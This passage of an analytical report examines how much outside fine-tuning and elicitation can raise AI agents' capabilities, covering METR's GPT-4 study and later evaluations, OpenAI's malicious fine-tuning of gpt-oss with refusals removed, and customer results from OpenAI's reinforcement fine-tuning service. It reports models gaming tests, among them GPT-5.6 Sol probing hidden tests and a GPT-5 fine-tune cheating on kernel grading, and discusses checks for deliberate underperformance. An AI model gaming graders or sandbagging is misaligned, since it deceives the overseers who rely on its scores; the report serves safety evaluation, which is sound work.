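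For comparison with the 26 points, METR also ran its best harness with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Replacing that model with GPT-4 gave about the same gain as OpenAI's post-training had. Although the GPT-4 base model had more pre-training than GPT-3.5 Turbo, it could do little as an agent until OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. METR concluded that evaluators should make sure a model has had at least this kind of training before they test it.

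The choice of starting harness also affects how large an evaluator's gain looks. METR tried two open-source agents with the same model, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest harness. An evaluator who started from either one would have reported a larger gain for the same final score.

### No fine-tuning of the acting model

METR's improvements used four of the five kinds of post-training enhancement that Davidson and colleagues distinguish, all except better data for fine-tuning. METR fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4 only to serve as the reward model, which learned to rate actions from 8,947 human ratings. At each step, the unchanged June release proposed eight actions, the reward model scored them, and the harness carried out the highest-scoring one.

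This kind of selection can make an agent more reliable, but it can only choose among actions that the original model proposes. If the model has a 20% chance of proposing a good action at some step, eight independent proposals have an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of including at least one, and a perfect reward model would always find it. If the model's chance is only 1%, eight proposals raise it to just under 8%. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories changes the model's probabilities, so it could make the rare action common.

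METR listed fine-tuning the action-generating model on human demonstrations among the obvious techniques it had not tried, so the 8 points estimate only what prompts, tools and selection added to GPT-4. The gains on small open models, such as the 22 points that Raoof and colleagues added to Qwen3-32B, came from SFT. The two studies therefore don't show that GPT-4 had less left to gain from SFT than Qwen3-32B did.

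OpenAI's post-training in 2023 also differed greatly from the in-house agent training of 2026. Between the base model and the June release, it turned a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, a large change that happens only once. METR's evidence about a model "competently fine-tuned for agency" therefore comes from a model with far less agent training than DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K3. If in-house training reduces the gains that outsiders can make, a study of GPT-4 would underestimate that reduction.

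### Why the figures could be too high or too low

METR thought its estimates might be too high for two reasons. First, it had picked tasks that it expected to be suitably difficult for its current agents. It had tested some task families beforehand with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept only those where the agent solved something. A broader set, with more tasks that were trivial or hopeless for every agent, would have shown smaller differences between agents. Second, METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. A better prompt might have raised the base model's 5% and so reduced OpenAI's gain.

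Other problems could have made the estimates too low. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered only SFT, and METR believed it probably adjusted just a small number of parameters. Someone with the weights could run agentic RL and train every layer. METR also described its own techniques as somewhat idiosyncratic. The tasks were mostly ordinary, and METR pointed out that dangerous skills might be less similar to the work OpenAI had already optimised GPT-4 for, which could leave more room for easy improvements.

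Most of these corrections would bring the two gains closer together. More work on the base model would reduce OpenAI's 26-point gain, while better access and more varied techniques would increase METR's 8-point gain. Task selection is the exception, since it probably inflated both.

METR expected "substantial headroom to remain" beyond the 8 points. In the guide to its evaluation resources, published with the study, METR added that much better results were probably possible, especially with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

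### A safety margin for later gains

METR ran the study to help developers decide whether it is safe to keep a model's weights, use the model internally, release it or train a larger one. These decisions depend on the score the model could reach with later improvements. The example evaluation protocol that METR (2024) published therefore recommends a safety margin. The evaluator adjusts the model's measured score upwards for gains that could plausibly follow, then compares the adjusted score with a threshold the developer set in advance.

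The protocol converts success rates into a length of time. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, where a task at level *n* takes a skilled person between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. The evaluator adds the average success rates for the seven levels to get L, and the score in hours is H = 4^L / 60. In one of METR's invented examples, an agent has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0%, so L is 3.34 and the score is about 1.7 hours.

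That formula shows how the uncertainty in the GPT-4 study could affect a safety margin. If further elicitation added 8 points at each of the three levels between 15 minutes and 16 hours, the total would rise to 3.58 and the score to 2.4 hours. With 16 points at each level, the score would be 3.3 hours, and with no gain it would stay at 1.7. If the developer had set its threshold at 3 hours, the model would stay below it on the central estimate of 8 points but exceed it at the upper end of 16. This is only an illustration, because the GPT-4 study used different tasks. METR suggested that similar experiments could establish how the score in hours grows with elicitation effort.

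The right margin depends on the decision. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for any fine-tuning that others might do, and one that plans a larger training run has to allow for the extra compute. METR did not feel able to defend a single adjustment for every case. Instead, it offered what it called a very conservative bound, that a model scoring below 1 hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after another fourfold increase in effective training compute.

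METR suggested about a month of elicitation before an evaluator settles on a score. If a team at an AI developer cannot get much more out of a model in that time, METR considered this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team might have missed an easy trick, and general progress in agent methods could make improvements much easier a year later. Such progress is a bigger problem if the developer has published the weights, because it cannot withdraw them when better methods appear.

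Under METR's elicitation guidelines, the source of the distinction between spurious and real failures, evaluators should declare that their margin is sufficient. The guidelines also propose checking this afterwards, either by having another team try to improve the score substantially or by comparing the evaluators' projection with how well agents using the model perform later.

### METR's evaluations since then

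METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of named models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. METR's reports on two of the later models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026, describe no fine-tuning by METR. They rely on access through an interface, METR's own harness, and information from OpenAI.

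METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR gave the agent up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used, but the model gained little beyond 5 million. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which seemed to do worse than its own, and reported a similar result for commercial harnesses in February 2026.

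METR did not test directly whether fine-tuning could have raised that figure. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. METR also examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible and found no sign that it was underperforming on purpose. That check can miss a model that doesn't write down its intention. METR's guidelines recommend active elicitation partly because it makes gaming harder, and it works without relying on what the model writes.

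METR still used a safety margin, but now derived it from the trend across models. It resampled its data on OpenAI's past models many times, estimated from each sample how quickly their time horizons had grown, and projected that growth forward. It also allowed for the chance that OpenAI had similar models in internal use 60 days before release. The upper end of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR set its overall upper bound for the following six months at 20 hours and judged that a model at that level would still pose a low risk in the scenarios it considered.

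A margin this wide would also cover a modest gain from outside fine-tuning on the current model. But the projection starts from measured scores, which gives it a weakness that an elicitation experiment would not have. If METR's methods draw out only half of the time horizon each model could reach, the projected horizon will also be half as long as it should be.

Cheating was a larger problem in later measurements. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In some attempts the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71. METR considered none of these figures robust. Differences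 this large would make it hard to detect a gain of a few points from fine-tuning. Agentic RL with a flawed scorer could also teach a model to cheat more.

OpenAI also supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it called "railfree", presumably one with fewer refusals or other safeguards. METR's guidelines list refusals among the failures that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. If the developer provides a model without refusals, the evaluator doesn't need to do that fine-tuning, but it relies on the developer to have removed them properly.

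METR's questions have also changed. In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks through an interface over 10 business days, to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence at the company. In the published version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of public models on the same subject.

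Measuring how much a model helps its developer's researchers does not require estimating what an outsider could do with stolen weights. METR looked closely at fine-tuning in 2025, when it reviewed experiments on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, but OpenAI had done the fine-tuning itself.

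## gpt-oss, when OpenAI tried to raise its own open model's risky capabilities

In 2025, before publishing the weights of its open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model that chooses the agent's actions, which METR had not done in its study of GPT-4. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment. OpenAI gave a nearly finished version of the model further agentic RL to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and computer security, a method called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, so the experiment directly measures how much additional fine-tuning helps. In security, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

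### A developer standing in for an attacker

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know what others could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good RL software, the means to collect training data in a harmful field and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own software for training reasoning models and its most effective internal RL techniques, a combination few real attackers could match.

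The attacker's assumed computing budget was roughly equal to the cost of the main training run for gpt-oss-120b. That run took 2.1 million GPU-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Good training tasks were probably harder to obtain than computing power.

The model was also already a capable agent. It is a mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of which process any given token. OpenAI post-trained it with RL techniques similar to those behind o3, one of its most capable closed models at the time, and taught it to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that software developers supply. At its highest reasoning setting, the released model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while the untuned Qwen3-32B solved 29.1% in a different harness.

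OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, covers a third field, AI self-improvement, which includes software engineering and AI research. Wallace and colleagues did no extra training to raise the model's capabilities in this field. They considered the model far from a worrying level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change this. Its main RL training had included many software and research tasks, so they thought the released version probably had only a small elicitation gap left. They tested the released model and a version without refusals on such work, but they didn't measure how much further training on software tasks would help. OpenAI assumed the gain would be small, though developers concentrate much of their agent training on software.

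### A slight rise in security

The security training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Software can check the answer, which makes the challenges convenient for RL. The researchers trained on 264 challenges from high-school competitions, university competitions and an uncategorised group, and kept the professional level for the final test. They decided when to stop training using Cybench, a separate public benchmark, after removing its challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

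The model worked in a terminal and could browse the web. Solutions to public challenges are often online, so the researchers blocked sites that held them and pages that contained a challenge's answer. They saw no cheating through the browser.

After this training, the model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. In OpenAI's model card, the tuned model is 3 percentage points behind o3. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the framework's "High" level in security, so the tuned model was below it too.

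The second test used five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where an agent has to carry out a series of steps to reach a goal. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, whereas the model card reports that none did. Either way, the test could have missed a small gain. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and a model that fails 30 independent trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%. The results are good evidence that the tuned model could not reliably run a whole operation by itself, but they reveal little about whether training had improved it.

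The scoring rule on the professional challenges could also have hidden progress. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the challenge is 1 − (1 − p)¹². A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts therefore has a 98.6% chance, so doubling its success rate to 60% could raise the score by only 1.4 points. On a challenge the model rarely solves, the rule magnifies small gains, and a rise from 2% to 4% per attempt lifts the score from 22% to 39%. The score therefore mainly reflects whether new challenges have come within reach, and it can miss improvements in reliability. Most of the gains on software benchmarks elsewhere are in single-attempt success, so they are not directly comparable.

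Wallace and colleagues tried three other methods, and none added more than four percentage points:

- For SFT, they collected successful trajectories from an internal precursor to o3. They also had gpt-oss reword these in its own style, so that the examples would be closer to what it would naturally write. Neither version helped.
- For best-of-k sampling within an attempt, the model proposed several next actions at each step and then chose among them itself.
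- For repeated attempts, they measured how the score rose as the model got more tries at each challenge.

The failure of SFT is easier to explain than the failure of RL. o3 scored only 3 points higher than the tuned model, so the model probably had little to learn from o3's precursor. Fang and colleagues saw the same thing with their coding specialist. Best-of-k sampling has the same limitation as METR's reward model.

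Repeated attempts eventually raise the score. To estimate how many the model would need, the researchers fitted the formula 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)) to its results, where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that in private, for example when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many attempts would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

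### Biology, where removing refusals did much of the work

The same approach raised scores substantially on many of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues used expert biology data to train the model to answer questions while browsing, and they also trained it not to refuse. They attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool.

The clearest case is a set of long-form questions about biological threats, on which the released model scored 0 because it refused every question. After training, it passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Much of the knowledge was already in the weights, so that rise overstates what the training taught it. Most of the other biology tests use harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and the model seldom refused them. On one of these tests, the model stayed below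 the experts even after the researchers added training data aimed at that weakness. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on a single internal biology test and trailed it on the others.

OpenAI could separate these two sources of gain because it also tested a version of gpt-oss with refusals removed and no training in the field. The difference between that version and the released model is ability that refusals had concealed. Any further gain in the fully trained version reflects better skill or better use of tools. A safety evaluator has to count both gains because an attacker can obtain both, but only the second helps show whether a developer's own agent training leaves less for others to add. Hahm and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Flash combined the two. In the security tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, so removing refusals could not have raised its score.

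The browsing result is harder to interpret. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse before the experiment, so if further practice raised its biology scores, the earlier training had left room to improve that skill. But some of the gain may come from access to the web, which has facts the model lacks.

When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice biology question and took the most common answer, the score did not improve. They also looked at whether OpenAI's filtering of biological material from the pre-training data had left an easy gain for outsiders. The filtering had cut some of that material by about half, yet gpt-oss matched o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without this reduction, on biology tests. They took this as a sign that an attacker might gain little from extra pre-training on biology. But they also list, as a limitation,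 the possibility that restoring the filtered documents would add more than RL did.

To help decide whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI also compared it with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but often only by a small margin. The comparison exaggerates its lead because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models.

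### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method before release: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR published its account in October 2025. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one passage because it referred to a confidential draft, but METR did not change its conclusions.

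OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations that would improve elicitation or add tests, concerned catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data. METR read an early draft about malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards. METR did not assess the overall capabilities of gpt-oss or whether releasing it was wise. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and then published the result.

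METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while the categories in METR's summary add up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent ones. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance, added training data closer to that test and reported how often the model refused before and after the training. According to the model card, the researchers also checked their training settings with colleagues at OpenAI and changed them where necessary, so poor settings are a less likely explanation for the small security gain.

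OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth recommendation, to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". It told METR that it had preregistered thresholds for biology internally, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that the tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the level that would have changed OpenAI's decision. They therefore can't tell how large an elicitation gap would have been enough to change it.

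The 14-day limit also matters for the security result. It left time to add a test or rerun an evaluation, but it probably ruled out a recommendation to collect thousands of varied new training tasks. Although OpenAI adopted most of the reviewers' urgent suggestions, the security training set still contained only 264 challenges.

OpenAI later relied on the study for versions of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned to classify content. According to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, that training included no additional biology or security data, so OpenAI decided that the earlier worst-case estimates also applied to the new models and did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning.

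### Whether in-house training explains the small gain

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why further training did little to improve the model's security performance. Removing refusals made no difference where the model never refused. Browsing rarely helped either. The tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and what it found helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of the failures they saw reflected weak general agent ability and had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, struggled with tools, abandoned promising approaches too soon, made too little use of hints and sometimes guessed the answer. They concluded that, since OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in general agent skills, it was not surprising that training specific to security did not help much.

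The hypothesis of shrinking gains predicts a small rise, but not this list of failures. ARC Evals would class some of them, such as malformed tool calls, as spurious. If such failures were still common, gpt-oss had room to improve as an agent, and the extra training did not produce that improvement.

A plausible reason is that the training set was small, covered one type of task and may have contained few challenges of useful difficulty. It included high-school challenges, for which OpenAI no longer reports scores because they are too easy to be informative about risk. With many RL methods, including DeepSeek's, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all end the same way. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability q, the chance of this in a group of eight is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 66% when q is either 0.95 or 0.05. If OpenAI's method works this way, the model would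 learn very little from challenges that it almost always or almost never solves.

The failures could still have a different cause. A model may give up early because it cannot see how to proceed, or guess because it lacks the necessary knowledge, and someone reading the transcript would then mistake a real limit for poor persistence. Perhaps no practical amount of training can make a model of this size much more reliable. To test these explanations, OpenAI would have had to train gpt-oss-120b on a broad set of agent tasks and then repeat the security test, which Wallace and colleagues did not do.

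A later experiment shows that more training can fix such failures in a different model that its developer had already trained as an agent. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot's open coding model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. They used RL alone and adjusted only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. The model went through the tasks once, making eight attempts at each, about 14,000 in total.

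Their reward gave partial credit. On tasks that change an existing codebase, it was the share of requested checks that passed, but it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25, and one that passed all 12 but broke one old test earned nothing. Because failed attempts can still differ in reward, the model can learn from tasks it never fully solves. Capture-the-flag challenges have no natural form of partial credit, because an attempt either finds the flag or does not.

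| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repairs across several files | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 | 12% |
| DeepSWE | new features in existing projects | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | longer and harder command-line work | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 11% |
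| Terminal-Bench 4 | revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8% |
| SWE-Marathon | complete systems that take hours to build | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 21% |

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from evidence that expert-written tasks are valuable. They tested the trained model only once on each benchmark, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one. They took the untrained model's scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from public leaderboards. In their own run, the untrained model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE, which would make that gain larger. The overall improvement across the independent sets of tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

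Before training, the Kimi model made mistakes similar to those Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss. In 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Typically, the model had built most of the feature, dropped one requirement and declared the work finished, or had tested only the cases that its own code already handled. After training, it checked its work against the full specification and took fewer steps. Its median on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly had the knowledge it needed and learned how to finish a task.

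This weakens the argument that general agent training makes further gains unlikely. Moonshot had trained the Kimi models heavily as agents, yet training on 1,700 tasks could still fix some general failures. The same might not have happened with gpt-oss, because the Kimi model is far larger, coding differs from security, and single-attempt scores reward reliability that OpenAI's 12-attempt rule partly hides. Mehta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that much of RL's improvement to single-attempt scores on reasoning tasks comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

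### Later training of gpt-oss for search

Some evidence suggests that gpt-oss itself had room to improve on ordinary agent work. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) lists the untuned gpt-oss-120b at 18.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at 3.1%. In the same harness, Qwen3-32B rose from 3.4% to 24.3% after SFT on 15,000 trajectories. Qwen3-32B started far behind gpt-oss-120b and finished ahead of it, which suggests that similar training would help gpt-oss-120b too. Differences in architecture and test settings make this uncertain. Raoof and colleagues, for instance, measured the same untuned Qwen model at 7.5%.

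The search-database company Chroma (2026) ran a more direct test, training gpt-oss-20b to find documents for another model to use. OpenAI had given this smaller model the same kind of post-training as gpt-oss-120b, including training with a browsing tool. Chroma generated over 8,000 search tasks, used SFT on trajectories from larger models to teach the format and some basic behaviors, and then applied agentic RL. Training converged after about 230 steps of 1,024 attempts each, or roughly 235,000 attempts.

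The share of tasks in which the model returned a document containing the answer rose from 54.1% to 79.8%, cutting failures by 56%. The table gives Chroma's results by domain, using only the harder questions for the web and finance. The last column shows the untuned gpt-oss-120b for comparison.

| Domain | gpt-oss-20b before (%) | gpt-oss-20b after (%) | Gain in points | Share of failures removed | gpt-oss-120b, untuned (%) |
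|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 58 | 88 | 30 | 71% | 72 |
| Finance | 42 | 64 | 22 | 38% | 58 |
| Legal (patents) | 58 | 89 | 31 | 74% | 76 |
| Email | 75 | 92 | 17 | 68% | 89 |

Fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the model's failures on email, a domain Chroma had not trained it on, so the model had not merely memorised facts about the training domains. The RL stage used only legal, patent and web questions, so it left out finance too. The tuned small model beat the untuned larger one in all four domains. Chroma generated the questions and ran the tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

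Part of the gain came from learning an unfamiliar harness. Chroma gave the model a small working memory and a tool for discarding documents to free up space. Before training, the model found 64% of the relevant documents but included only 36% in its final answer. After training, it found 74% and included 64%, so it improved more at keeping and returning relevant documents than at finding them. The harness also lowered GPT-5.2's score on the finance questions, which was 65% with the same restrictions and 80% when Chroma gave it a much larger memory and removed the discarding tool.

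Gains of this size in a model that its developer had already trained to browse show that in-house agent training can leave room for improvement. Compared with the security experiment, Chroma used about 30 times as many tasks, a reward with partial credit and a harness that the model had never seen. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain.

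## Closed reasoning models tuned through OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open model such as gpt-oss, but outsiders can fine-tune a closed model such as GPT-5 only through its developer's service, because the developer doesn't release the weights. When METR studied GPT-4 in 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered only SFT. In May 2025, OpenAI added reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) for o4-mini, a small reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering. Later that year, it let selected customers apply agentic RL to GPT-5, and those customers reported that their agents became somewhat more accurate and much faster. OpenAI began to close the service in May 2026.

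### Training a model without seeing its weights

In ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second language model that gives each answer a numerical score. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several answers to each prompt, grades them and changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can send requests to the changed model but never receives its weights.

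Ordinary RFT cannot train an agent properly because the model has no access to the customer's tools during training. Agent RFT removes this limit. Hang and Zhou (2025), speaking for OpenAI's fine-tuning team in *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, explained that the customer puts each tool on a server that OpenAI can reach over the internet. During training, the model chooses a tool and its inputs, and the customer's server runs the call and returns the result. When the model gives its final answer, the customer's grader returns a score. Every call in one attempt carries the same identifier, so the customer can record everything the agent did and grade the whole trajectory.

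In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang worked through an example based on FinQA, a public test of questions about company accounts. In the original test, the model receives the right financial report along with the question. OpenAI's team hid the report among about 2,800 documents and gave the model at most 10 tool calls to search the documents, list files or open a file. Asked for Intel's five-year cumulative return in 2013, the model found the right page after a few calls and answered 114%. A language model graded the answers, because exact matching would have penalised harmless differences in units and formatting. Over about 50 training steps, the average grade on separate validation questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65.

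OpenAI tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot help a model that never succeeds at a task, or one that always gets the top score. But the tasks a model has never solved are often the ones a safety evaluator cares about most. OpenAI also screens the training data automatically before a job starts, for what it calls product safety reasons, so it might block a set of dangerous biology or hacking tasks. Someone who had stolen the weights would face neither this screening nor the service's limit of 50,000 training examples.

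### The gains that OpenAI presented

Across two talks, one by Hang and Zhou and the other by Zi and Hang, the speakers reported results from seven customers. The table lists these results and the FinQA example. GPT-5 was the starting model for Qodo, Cosine and Mako.

| Customer and task | Training examples | Reported gain in quality | Reported change in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, choosing which files to edit | about 100, then 1,000 | 5 points, then 10 | from 8–10 steps to 4 |
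| Qodo, answering questions about code | about 1,000 | recall of relevant facts from 0.68 to 0.74 | 10–15% fewer tool-call steps |
| Cosine, coding for large companies | – | best results on several benchmarks | very long runs largely disappeared |
| Mako, writing fast code for graphics processors | about 100 | 72% better than the previous best | – |
| Ambience, assigning medical billing codes | – | 5 points | responses 18% faster |
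| Rogo, financial research | – | 21% better attribution to evidence | – |
| Genspark, making presentations | – | 88% improvement on the worst cases | – |
| OpenAI, modified FinQA | – | average grade from 0.53 to 0.65 | fewer tool calls and reasoning tokens |

Only Qodo's result and the FinQA example include a starting score. Qodo's code review tool includes an agent that answers developers' questions about large codebases. The company trained GPT-5 on real questions from eight codebases and rewarded it for the share of relevant facts it retrieved. The score rose from 0.68 to 0.74, so the trained agent found about 19% of the facts it had previously missed. The FinQA run closed 26% of the gap to a perfect grade. Raoof and colleagues removed 28% of Qwen3-32B's failures on average, from a much lower starting point. The measures differ too much for a close comparison, but Qodo's result shows that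 GPT-5 could still improve with outside training.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained only the planning stage, in which the agent reads a codebase and decides which files to change. The training data paired users' requests with the files those users had actually edited. The reward was the F1 score, which is twice the number of correctly chosen files divided by the sum of the number of files the agent chose and the number the user had edited. Using ten times as many examples raised the gain from 5 to 10 points, so a larger set might have raised it further.

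Cosine's agent had 30 tools, including a terminal and a browser. Its first grader gave partial credit for attempts, and the model learned to improve its style and tone instead of producing code that worked. Cosine then rewarded only code that passed its tests, and it enlarged the batches so that each would still contain some successes. According to Zi and Hang, the trained model outperformed the best existing ones on benchmarks including SWE-bench and DeepCodeBench. Without scores from before and after training, it is unclear how much the training added. Agents' scores on DeepCodeBench also vary widely for other reasons. Qodo (2025) reported 80% for its own research agent, 74% for OpenAI's Codex and 64% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

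Mako's 72% improvement reflects both fine-tuning and extra attempts. The company fine-tuned GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Early in training, the model found seven ways to cheat, such as returning the reference code or a kernel that did nothing, so Mako added a second language model to detect these tricks and a check that the new kernel ran. Mako then had the fine-tuned model make three attempts at each task and kept the best. GPT-5 could also have had the extra attempts without fine-tuning.

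### Accuracy and effort

Much of the benefit to customers was speed. Cognition's agent used to alternate between reasoning and single tool calls, but after training it launched many calls at once in its first step. Qodo's agent sometimes made more than 15 calls to answer one question before training, and usually two to four afterwards. Customers can also train for speed by penalising long attempts. In an example from Hang and Zhou, an attempt that reaches an eleventh tool call gets a reward of −1, while one that finishes in ten or fewer gets 0.7.

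These savings matter to a company whose users are waiting, but they don't let the agent do anything new if it already had enough time. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do usually gives it a generous budget. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from the largest token budgets, so a version that needed half as many tokens would probably have scored about the same.

Efficiency raises the success rate when a limit would otherwise stop the agent before it finishes. In the FinQA example, the agent had only 10 calls to find one report among 2,800 documents. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from using those calls better, and the model might have found more reports without fine-tuning if it had been allowed 50 calls.

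### TensorZero's test of o4-mini

Public tests of the service are rarer. Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* compares untuned o4-mini, o4-mini after RFT, and GPT-4.1 mini after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). GPT-4.1 mini is a cheaper model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. The test comes from TensorZero, a vendor whose software runs such fine-tuning jobs, so it has an interest in the subject. However, TensorZero published the code, and its results do not all favour fine-tuning.

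| Test | RFT training data | Cost of RFT | Cost of SFT on the same data | Cost of SFT on all the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL++, finding names in text | 10 examples | $65.07 | $0.09 | $0.41 | RFT helped, but SFT on all the data did better |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | 17 responses from 2 conversations | $168.57 | $0.70 | $3.29 | RFT helped, and SFT fell below the baseline |
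| τ-bench retail, customer service | – | – | – | – | SFT did better, and RFT lowered the score |

Jesson reports scores as pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If the success rate per attempt rises from 80% to 90%, the chance that five attempts all succeed rises from 33% to 59%. Improvements in reliability therefore look large on this measure, whereas OpenAI's 12-attempt rule for gpt-oss could hide them.

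The customer-service result is surprising because Chen and Yuille found that online RL did far better than ordinary SFT on the same benchmark. The results probably differ because the public RFT service does not let the model use tools during training. Jesson's data consisted of individual responses from recorded conversations, so the grader presumably scored each response separately. The model would then not have learned whether a response that scored well went on to solve the customer's problem.

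The comparison also used different models, o4-mini for RFT and GPT-4.1 mini for SFT, so a difference between the results could come from the model or the training method. The budgets were very small. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, and Jesson estimated that RFT on all the available data would have cost about $134 for finding names and $401 for command-line work. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers assumed a seven-figure budget when they considered what an attacker could do to gpt-oss. A $169 run can show that a gain is possible at low cost, but we would learn almost nothing from its failure about what a larger run could achieve.

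### Why these gains are weak evidence on headroom

OpenAI's speakers were presenting a product to potential customers and chose cases where it had worked. Hang also advised customers to try Agent RFT only when the model sometimes does much better on a second or third attempt at the same task, which screens out tasks where training is unlikely to help. The average gain across all customers who tried the service is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

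He also recommended improving prompts and tools first. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC*, he thinks these improvements often help a great deal but can plateau on tasks that need consistent reasoning across many tool calls. It's unclear how much of this work each customer had done before measuring its baseline. If a customer had spent little time on prompts, it could have achieved some of the reported gain without training.

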